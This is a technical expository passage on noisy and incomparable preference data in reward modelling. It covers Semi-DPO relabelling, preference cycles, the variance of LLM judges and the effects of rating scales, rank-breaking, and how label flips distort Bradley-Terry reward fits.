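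The proposed remedy, Semi-DPO, drops about 12% of the pairs in the Pick-a-Pic V2 dataset as ties, which leaves 851,293 human choices. Five automatic scorers check each choice, and a pair counts as clean only if all five agree with the human. This holds for 176,999 pairs, or about 21%, compared with the 3% expected if each scorer guessed at random. The image model trains on the clean pairs first. It then relabels the rest, using the sign of its own margin to pick the winner and the size of the margin as its confidence. It relabels each pair separately at different stages of noise removal, so one image can win at the stages that set the composition and the other at the stages that fill in detail. The next round of training uses only the confident new labels.

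Many of the 79% of pairs that fail the filter must fail because a scorer is wrong, not because of a conflict. In a comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the five scorers match people's overall choices only 63–70% of the time. None of the five matches human judgements of detail more than about 62% of the time, so their unanimity is weak evidence about that dimension. The relabelling is also weakest at the noisiest stage, where generation begins and composition matters most. On held-out clean pairs, the model's accuracy is only 59% at that stage, compared with 71–73% over most of the process.

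The table shows how often each scorer scored images from Semi-DPO higher than images from Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The base models are Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

| Automatic scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| HPS v2 | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| PickScore | 76.3% | 42.9% |
| Aesthetic score | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| CLIP score (match to the prompt) | 53.5% | 44.0% |
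| MPS | 69.0% | 60.5% |

Every scorer except MPS was also used to choose the training data, so MPS is the fairest of the six. Semi-DPO does better on MPS with both models, but on SDXL it does worse on PickScore and on matching the prompt. With the smaller model, training on the clean pairs alone beat Diffusion-DPO trained on all the pairs (10.55 against 10.14 on MPS), and relabelling raised the score to 11.03.

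*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) offers better evidence that the problem is the single label, not the conflicting pairs themselves. Standard DPO did 11.5% worse when trained only on conflicting image pairs than when trained on a random sample. MCDPO, which accounts for the separate dimensions, averaged 77.0 when trained only on the conflicting pairs, while standard DPO trained on the random sample averaged 66.7.

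### One score for a partial order

A reward model gives each response a single number, which can't represent incomparability. The vaccine answers would need scores under which A beats B, C beats D and no other pair has a winner. A and D would then need equal scores, and so would B and D. That would make the scores of A and B equal, although A is better than B on both counts.

A score can at best fill in the missing rankings. Of the 24 ways to order four responses, six put A above B and C above D. A comes first in three of these and C in the other three. A reward model that produced any of the six would at least preserve every ranking on which the two criteria agree.

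The best-fitting reward may not do even that. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle that a developer wants a model to follow as a voter that compares responses. They ask whether the learned reward is Pareto optimal, meaning it always ranks response x above response y when every principle does. Ge and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of a response's features, may not be Pareto optimal.

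A small example shows how. Score four new responses on helpfulness and safety, and let each principle label every pair correctly by its own standard. Helpfulness counts double. Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss gives 0.165 × helpfulness − 0.053 × safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| R | 1 | −3 | 0.32 |
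| S | 4 | −4 | 0.87 |

Q is more helpful and safer than P, yet its reward is lower. When the principles disagree, the more helpful response always wins, and here the much more helpful responses are also much less safe. Low safety therefore predicts winning, and the fit gives safety a negative weight. Because P and Q are so close, ranking them the wrong way round barely increases the loss, which is 0.70 on that pair, compared with 0.69 if their rewards were equal. Hollender and Kraiczy explain the effect as a limited budget. Disagreement between principles penalises large rewards, and comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have the most influence on how the fit allocates the remaining budget.

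The reversal can still happen with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models. Their proofs use data built for the purpose, with the reversed pair extremely close together, so they don't show how often real reward models produce reversals.

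Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear reward never reverses a unanimous verdict if the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space evenly, all have the same length, and at least two principles differ. Covering the directions evenly does not guarantee this when lengths vary. Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

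### Cycles, and the need to choose

Neither a partial order nor a score can represent a cycle of preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where two thirds of judgements favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference requires a reward difference of log 2, or 0.69. These add up to 2.08 round the cycle, but the differences between any three numbers must add up to zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it would for a three-way tie, so it predicts 50% for pairs on which judges have a clear preference.

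A vector for each response avoids this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, compute the log-odds that response i beats response j, in the simplest case, as

v_i1 · v_j2 − v_i2 · v_j1,

where v_i1 and v_i2 are the two coordinates of response i. If the second coordinate is always 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Three arrows of length 0.9, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the two-thirds cycle. With enough coordinates, vectors can match any table of pairwise log-odds, including one where A+ beats A while C stays at 50% against both. In their tests on cyclic preferences this model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing. But 50% still doesn't reveal whether judges found two responses equally good or disagreed about which criterion matters.

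A chatbot has to answer even when the best responses are incomparable, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. That rule doesn't have to be a single score. For the vaccine question, the rule could be to give either A or C, since other responses beat B and D on both counts. For cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes methods for finding the language model with the best chance of winning against its strongest rival. In the two-thirds cycle, a model that always gives the same response loses two thirds of the time to one of the other responses, while a model that gives each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any rival.

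With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between A and C would be enough to make the trained model almost never produce the one with the lower reward. Equal rewards would leave the odds between A and C unchanged, and the model could still learn to give A to a nurse and C to a ten-year-old.

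## When the measurement cannot separate close candidates

Many preference datasets contain no direct comparisons. A person, a language model or an instrument scores each response separately, and a program labels the higher-scoring response as chosen and the other as rejected. The program does this whenever two scores differ, even if the difference is pure error. The closer two responses are in quality, the more often random error causes the worse one to be labeled as chosen, with no sharp threshold like the one in a semiorder.

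### The chance of a wrong order

Suppose a judge scores two summaries whose true qualities are 7.3 and 7.0 on a ten-point scale. Each score is the true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. If Δ is the true gap, the score gap equals Δ plus the difference between two errors. Their variances add, so this difference has a standard deviation of s√2. The label is wrong when it outweighs the true gap, which happens with probability

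P(wrong label) = Φ(−Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If s is 0.6, then Δ = 0.5s, and the formula gives a chance of Φ(−0.35), or 36%, of ranking the two summaries in the wrong order, which is not much better than the 50% from tossing a coin.

Scoring each summary n times and averaging divides s by √n. Since Φ(−1.645) is 5%, reducing wrong labels to 5% takes

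n = 2 × 1.645² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 5.4 × (s/Δ)².

For the two summaries, the formula gives 21.6, so the judge needs to score each of them 22 times. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of repeats.

| True gap | Wrong labels with one score each | Scores per response for 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25s | 43% | 87 |
| 0.5s | 36% | 22 |
| s | 24% | 6 |
| 2s | 8% | 2 |
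| 2.33s | 5% | 1 |

If "reliably" means 95% of the time, the resolution of a single score is therefore 2.33s, or 1.4 points for this judge.

The result doesn't depend much on the normal distribution. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study a broad family of error distributions that includes the normal and the logistic. They define a "resolution factor" as the chance of a right order minus the chance of a wrong one, which is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for the summaries. They prove that for any error in this family the factor is at least Δ/(s√6), up to a ceiling of two thirds. At a gap of 0.5s this is 0.20, so at most 40% of labels can be wrong. They also prove that, however a judge's noisy rankings are combined, the number needed in the worst case grows with the error variance divided by the square of the gap, apart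 from logarithmic factors.

Random error of this kind is compatible with preference training, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for some labels that contradict the ranking. Errors that don't average out are a more serious problem.

### When repeating the measurement helps

Averaging removes random error, but it may not remove the effect of a coarse scale. If the judge can only give whole numbers and makes no random errors, both summaries get a 7 every time, so repeating the measurement never breaks the tie. Some random error before rounding helps. With an error of 0.6, the first summary sometimes gets an 8, and the averages approach 7.3 and 7.0. With an error of 0.1, they approach 7.02 and 7.00, so the more precise judge needs far more repeats to separate the summaries. A judge that gives almost everything the top mark has the same problem, because it has no higher mark to give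 the better response.

Bias is worse, because more scores can make the wrong label more likely, as more annotators did with the long answer about rice. If the judge adds half a point to the weaker summary because it is longer, the label is wrong 59% of the time with one score per summary and 87% of the time with 22. Scores can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), one prompt for marking pupils' music analyses with GPT-4o-mini gave highly similar scores on every run, but those scores agreed less well with teachers' marks than the scores from another prompt did.

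A bias that affects both responses equally cancels in the score gap, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can produce identical labels. It does not cancel when different judges score the two responses. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences in harshness between model judges account for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores at the default settings. If a dataset compares one judge's 8 with another judge's 7, its labels may mostly reflect which judge was more lenient.

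### How much model judges vary

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the random error directly. For each of 29 questions, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two responses 50 times each. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between the two responses' mean scores was only 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. At those gaps, the formula implies that labels based on single scores would be wrong 41% and 34% of the time, and that lowering the error rate to 5% would take about 54 and 15 scores per response. The true gaps may be smaller, because a mean of 50 scores still contains some error. Yagubyan chose the responses to be closely matched, so these figures describe hard cases.

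The same judges also compared the two responses directly, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. This is well below the 34–41% from the formula, which suggests that seeing both responses together helps a judge separate them. Yagubyan argues instead that a forced choice exaggerates differences that barely show in the scores. Either reading could fit the data, because consistent verdicts may come from a consistent bias. For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured the response labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes this to position, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini had also written those responses and may have preferred its own work.

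Repeating a comparison had diminishing returns. A single comparison matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 comparisons were not enough to reach 95%. These numbers measure how quickly a judge's majority settles, not how often it is right.

Setting the models' sampling temperature to zero, which makes them pick the most probable next token, reduced the departures from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes labels more reproducible, but not necessarily more accurate. If a judge gives the same wrong answer every time, averaging its answers cannot correct the error.

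A temperature of zero does not guarantee stable verdicts either. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and then repeated the procedure unchanged. The judge gave each pair a verdict from −2 to 2 in both orders, and the average decided the outcome. Between runs, the outcome changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. The overall score is good enough for deciding which of two models is better, but a preference dataset would use each verdict as a separate label.

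Most of the unstable verdicts were close ones. Yorke took each prompt's margin from a separate run and found that the outcome changed for 43.4% of prompts with a margin of 0, 33.8% at 0.5, 17.6% at 1, and about 5% at 1.5 and 2. We would expect this decline from the formula, but the last two figures suggest that some instability remains even when the judge has a strong preference.

Yorke also tried a prompt that asked for the verdict without reasoning first and dropped some other instructions. With this prompt, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. A judge can become more repeatable by making fewer distinctions, and one that called every pair a tie would be perfectly repeatable.

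### Whether a finer scale helps

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 open models to rate responses one at a time. They used 5,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and sampled ten ratings per response. Even the most consistent models gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and some others only 40–50%.

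They then checked the ratings against GPT-4's preferences. Strict agreement requires the preferred response to get the higher rating, while tie-tolerant agreement also accepts equal ratings. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored 50.1% on the strict measure and 92.6% on the tolerant one. The difference between the two scores is the share of ties, and 100% minus the tolerant score is the share of pairs rated in the wrong order. The last column shows how often the order would be right if a coin toss settled the ties.

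| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Right order after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

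For Llama 3 70B, the finer scale recovered some real information, since right orders rose by 11 points and wrong ones by 4. For InternLM2.5 20B, strict agreement doubled but wrong orders rose by just as much, so the finer scale had turned its ties into guesses. A developer can easily drop ties before training, but guesses are hard to remove because they look like any other label in the dataset.

Another way to get finer scores is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Girrbach and colleagues tested this method, in which a model that puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 9 gives a score of 8.3. The result is roughly what averaging many sampled ratings would give, but it takes only one run. The method matched or improved on ordinary 1–10 ratings for most of the judges, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. It failed for one judge that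 didn't follow the prompt, and it doesn't address bias.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects how closely models agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average student and the average model, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, so a wider range didn't bring the models closer to people. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the range, not of rounding. The intraclass correlation also falls when one group is harsher than the other, though harshness wouldn't affect the order within a pair. The best scale varied by task. It was 0–10 for questions from MT-Bench, but with only 25 items per task, the differences may be due to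 chance.

Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across the different scales. Agreement averaged 0.94 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only 0.74 for the open-ended MT-Bench questions, where the least consistent model had an agreement of 0.48. Developers most need preference labels for open-ended questions, because these have no answer key.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 rating scales, some deliberately unusual. On a 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 ratings of its own responses. If each response in a pair independently had that chance of scoring 5, at least 62% of pairs would tie. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the model's most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5% of the time. Its scores seem to cluster on round numbers near the top of whichever scale it uses.

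Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale. When Kim and colleagues changed the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, the rescaled score moved by more than 10 points out of 100 in 12.7% of cases for GPT-5.4 and in 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't test how often this changed the order of two responses, and the preference label stays the same if both scores move by the same amount.

### How common close candidates are

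People also report more ties when candidates are close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among those where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Only six of the 34 pairs in the main analysis were that close, but across all the pairs, the tie rate also tended to fall as the winner's lead grew (correlation −0.58).

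Even between closely matched models, voters pick a winner in nearly four fifths of votes. Many of these may be genuine preferences, because two models that are equally good overall can still give very different answers to a particular question. But it takes many votes to establish which model is better overall. Lee calculates that if one model wins 56% of decisive votes, it takes about 730 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At 53%, it would take about 2,900, the same fourfold increase as for scores.

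Close pairs are also common in training data. UltraFeedback is a popular dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models rated the responses, and the higher-rated response in each pair was labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of these pairs have a score gap below 1, and 7,387 of them (12%) have a gap below 0.5.

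How many of these labels are wrong depends on the judge's error, which can't be estimated from the score gaps alone. If the error were 0.6, as for Yagubyan's judges, 12% of labels would be wrong at a true gap of 1 and 28% at a true gap of 0.5. A score gap is also a noisy estimate of the true gap, so some pairs with large score gaps are near-ties, and some with small ones are not.

*PrefSQA* (2026) found signs of the same problem in pairs of speech recordings labeled from listeners' average ratings. Three models trained to predict which recording sounded better made similar mistakes. The researchers suspect label noise, which they say dominates when the ratings are close. The shared mistakes fit that explanation, but close pairs would be harder for the models even if every label were correct.

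### One bad score, seven bad labels

Developers often get many pairs from one set of scores. Splitting a ranking into all its pairs is called rank-breaking. Eight responses to a prompt give 28 pairs, and each response appears in seven of them. Suppose the judge scores seven responses accurately but mistakenly gives the best one the lowest score. All seven of its pairs then have the wrong winner, so one bad score out of eight flips a quarter of the labels.

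Smaller scoring errors also affect several labels at once. Suppose response A is better than both B and C by 0.5s. Each label has a 36% chance of being wrong, so if the errors were independent, both would be wrong 13% of the time. But both labels use the same score for A, and if that score is too low, both are more likely to be wrong. The errors in the two score gaps therefore have a correlation of one half, which raises the chance that both labels are wrong to 21%.

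This violates the assumption that labels err independently, and it makes the dataset look more informative than it is, because the 28 labels contain no more evidence than the eight scores they came from. Scoring each response twice would add information.

*ResponseRank* (2025) cites a result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. If rankings follow this model, fitting Bradley-Terry to all the pairs estimates the same hidden scores as fitting the rankings directly. So with enough separate rankings, shared random errors don't by themselves bias the estimates. With only one ranking per prompt, however, no other ranking can offset a bad score.

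Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses avoids overlapping pairs, but the gap between their scores tends to overstate the difference in quality, because the top response often has a positive error and the bottom one a negative error. Even when eight responses are equally good, their highest and lowest scores differ by 2.8s on average. That is more than the 2.33s at which a pair chosen in advance would have only 5% wrong labels.

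Errors in scores are also harder to spot than errors in direct comparisons. When direct comparisons form a cycle, the developer can tell that something is wrong. Labels derived from a single set of scores can never form a cycle, so the 28 labels are consistent with one another however noisy the scores are.

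## What a reward model learns when the assumptions fail

Fitting a reward model produces scores whether or not the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold. Randomly flipped preference labels shrink the differences between scores but mostly preserve their order. Errors that depend on what a response contains can reverse the order, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct this. How much either problem matters depends partly on whether the later optimisation uses the size of the differences or only the order.

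### The preferences that the data encode

Pukdee and colleagues start from the dataset and don't assume that hidden scores exist. For a given prompt, let N(A, B) be the number of labels that favour A over B. The data then encode the preference probability

N(A, B) / (N(A, B) + N(B, A)).

If 30 labels favour A and 10 favour B, this is 75%, whatever produced the labels. (Dropping ties, or splitting them between the two responses, changes the number.) A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce all these probabilities exactly if, and only if, each response has a positive number h such that

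N(A, B) / N(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair in the data. The score of a response is then log h.

Preference data always fit Bradley-Terry when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Suppose A makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, while B makes up 20% of each. The odds that A is chosen over B are then (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.1) = 3. Here h is a response's share of the chosen responses divided by its share of the rejected ones, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. A developer who takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model therefore gets data that fit Bradley-Terry. But the score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, which isn't the same as quality. For example, bullet points raise the score if the strong model uses more of them.

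Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for dependence between the two responses, for example when someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Dependence is only a warning sign. In many preference datasets each response appears in just one pair, so no cycle can form, and some set of scores fits any preference probabilities. A reward model can still fit them poorly because a network's scores can't be set independently, and similar responses get similar scores.

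### The closest fit

When no available scores match the data, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the probabilities encoded in the data and the model's probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears, so which model is closest depends on which pairs the developer collected.

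In the earlier example of a two-thirds cycle, the best fit gives all three responses the same score when annotators compare every pair equally often. If their preferences stay the same but they compare the third response with the first only a tenth as often as they compare the other pairs, the best fit ranks the first response highest and the third lowest. It gives the first response a 63% chance of beating the second, and the second a 63% chance of beating the third. It gives the third response only a 26% chance of beating the first, although the third wins 67% of those comparisons.

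Raw win rates can also mislead when annotators compare some pairs more often than others. If they compare every pair equally often and the model fits a separate score to each response, the fitted scores rank responses by overall win rate. Otherwise the ranking by score may differ from the ranking by win rate even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, as *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes, because a response can win often by facing weak opponents.

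Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem on simulated preferences among 16 items. They built one dataset that fits a Bradley-Terry model and another that doesn't but has the same closest Bradley-Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores learned from each dataset approached the scores of that closest fit. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset and 6.6 points on the second. More data brings the model nearer to the closest fit but can't remove the error that the closest fit itself has on the second dataset.

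### Margin and connectivity

Two properties of the data determine how many comparisons a reward model needs. One is the margin, which here means the difference between two responses' target scores. A model's estimate of a difference of 2 can be off by as much as 1.9 and still give the right order, while an error of 0.2 can reverse a difference of 0.1.

The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter at test time. Take two scorings that the network could represent. If they nearly agree on the differences within every training pair but disagree widely about the test responses, the labels can't tell which is right. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as the smallest possible value, over all such scorings, of

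(mean squared disagreement about differences in training pairs) / (variance of the disagreement over test responses).

They prove that, with high probability and for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity),

where C falls with more data and rises with the flexibility of the network.

If every response has its own free score, connectivity depends only on which responses annotators compared. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each comparison as a unit resistor and bound the error for a pair using the resistance between the two responses, plus a term for how well connected the whole network of comparisons is. Ten direct comparisons give a resistance of 0.1, while a chain of ten single comparisons gives 10. Reward modelling could not give each response a free score, because it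 has too few comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that Chatbot Arena had over 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, whereas a preference dataset often has half as many comparisons as responses. Only the features that responses share, such as tone or correctness, connect one pair to another.

In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues raised accuracy by replacing the target scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, especially with few comparisons and on the closest pairs. To vary connectivity, they drew the rejected responses mostly from the worst responses, mostly from the best, or evenly from all of them. Favouring the worst or the best gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when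 margins were large.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, with fresh labels from a stronger reward model:

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mostly safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
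| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy is higher for SHP than for the two safety-related datasets despite SHP's smaller margin, which is consistent with connectivity having an effect. But HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and no better accuracy. The trained models assigned these margins, so a large margin could reflect overconfidence. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity.

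Other work also indicates that margins matter. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the quality lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Without assumptions about margins, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the rewards. If judges nearly always have a clear preference for the best response, it is almost proportional to the squared error itself. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. Sun and colleagues found that pairs made from the two middle-ranked of ten responses often failed to produce a useful reward model. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, and comparing them helped substantially.

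When the scores of two responses can differ only slightly, a loss close to the best achievable doesn't guarantee that a reward model ranks them correctly. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) considers two responses so similar that no network of a given kind can score them far apart. If the largest possible difference is 0.01, the best achievable loss on the pair is 0.688, while a network that hasn't learned the order and scores both the same has a loss of 0.693. Mohri and Zhong conclude that training must enforce a minimum margin between scores. However, their proof puts all the data on one such pair, and misranking two nearly identical responses usually does little harm.

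### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose a share p of judges prefer A to B, and an unrelated error then swaps each label with probability ε. A label favours A if the judge preferred A and no swap occurred, or if the judge preferred B and a swap did. The probability that the data encode is therefore

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With a flip rate of 20%, the fitted gaps between two responses' rewards are:

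| Preference probability p | Gap without flips | Probability with flips | Gap with flips | Share of gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

If labels are flipped at random with a probability ε below one half, a preference probability above 50% stays above 50%. The reward model therefore preserves the order of any two responses that it can score from their direct comparisons alone. But the flips shrink large reward gaps much more than small ones. When ε is 0.2, the fitted gap can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, however strongly judges agree. Some corrections invert the effect of the flips on the probabilities, but they need an estimate of ε.

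The uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose 99% of judges prefer A to C, 90% prefer B to D, and 90% prefer D to C. Without flips, A scores 4.60 above C and B scores 4.39 above C, so A is slightly better than B. If 20% of labels are flipped, A scores 1.35 above C, but B scores 2.09 above C, the sum of two gaps of about 1.05. The fit now puts B well ahead of A. More labels on the same three pairs won't change this, because flipping shrinks a large gap by a greater proportion than it shrinks small ones.

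Experiments with reward models broadly match the formula. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward margin halved when 16% of labels were swapped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. In the formula, a gap of 2.20 halves at a flip rate of 19% and a very small gap at 25%, so the smaller model is in the expected range. The larger one kept more of its margin than the formula allows, perhaps because it overfitted individual labels. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and was still above 61% with 30% swapped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also reports, on several datasets, that reward models became less confident long before they became less accurate.

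Average accuracy can hide losses on difficult pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives results on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons for reward models, after some of the training labels were replaced with random ones. A random label matches the original about half the time, so making 50% of the labels random flips about 25% of them. Average accuracy was 84% without noise, 80% with 25% random labels, 76% with 50%, and 72% with 75%. At 75%, accuracy was 87% on ordinary chat comparisons but 55% on difficult ones, which is close to guessing.

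### Flips that depend on content

The formula also shows that label flips reverse the order when ε exceeds one half for some kind of pair, because a true majority then becomes a minority in the data. In the earlier example about how long cooked rice keeps, suppose that 90% of careful judges would prefer the short, correct answer to the long, wrong one. If skimming swaps 60% of the labels, only 42% favour the correct answer, and the fitted gap is −0.32. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.72 to 0.07, so the right order is still just possible. With 10,000 labels, it runs from −0.36 to −0.28, which wrongly rules out the right order.

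A reward model can learn to prefer long, wrong answers to short, correct ones even when the overall flip rate is low. If annotators choose the long, wrong answer in 60% of such pairs, the pairs make up a tenth of the dataset, and all other labels are correct, the overall flip rate is only 6%. The reward model would look excellent on average but get these pairs wrong. Length bias reverses close comparisons more easily. If annotators act as though length added 0.5 to a response's score, most will choose the longer response whenever fewer than 62% would otherwise have preferred the shorter one.

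Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that lopsided errors are equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate. This is true for annotators who favour the response on the left, if the software places responses at random. One of their examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. If GPT-4's response is better in 80% of pairs, the average flip rate is 20%, but the labels are wrong in every pair where GPT-4's response is worse. A reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style will learn to reward it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability depend on features such as length.

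Finding the wrong labels is difficult if they follow a pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used ten reward models trained on the same HH-RLHF data in different orders. Each training pair's preference strength was the average of the models' margins. This average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so the models on average preferred the rejected response even after training on the label. Other pairs had averages near zero. In one of these, someone asks for help setting up a running routine. One response asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the person is looking for.

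GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels among the 500 strongest validation pairs, 54.4% among pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 weakest. Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data, sorted by strength. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other tenths produced useful models, although the strongest tenth didn't produce the best one, apparently because superficial patterns could distinguish the responses in its pairs. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made that data useful too.

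The sorting explains part of this result. The weakest pairs have labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will contradict most of the validation labels, whether the original labels are errors or a minority's taste. The ten models also share the biases of their training data. In the rice example, the 42% of labels that favour the correct answer would have negative strength, and reversing them would remove the only evidence against the bias.

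Wu's results seem to point the other way. Swapping the 30% of labels with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the highest left it largely intact. This is surprising, because clear pairs provide the strongest evidence. The two studies may not be comparable, since Wu describes the low-margin pairs as ambiguous, while many of the weakest pairs in Wang and colleagues' data had clearly negative margins. Wu tested two fairly small models on one dataset, so the finding needs replication.

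### Does only the order matter?

Random label flips may do little harm if they mostly preserve the order of the responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get preference probabilities right, because any increasing function of the true reward ranks responses in the same order. They assume only that annotators are more likely to be right when the gap in true reward is larger. They prove that a model whose order agrees closely enough with the noisy labels will also agree with the true order in most cases.

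For the theorem, "closely enough" means that the model matches more than 85% of labels. If labels are wrong as often as annotator agreement suggests, even a perfect ranking would usually fall short of that. The theorem therefore helps little with typical human data, though its conclusion may still hold.

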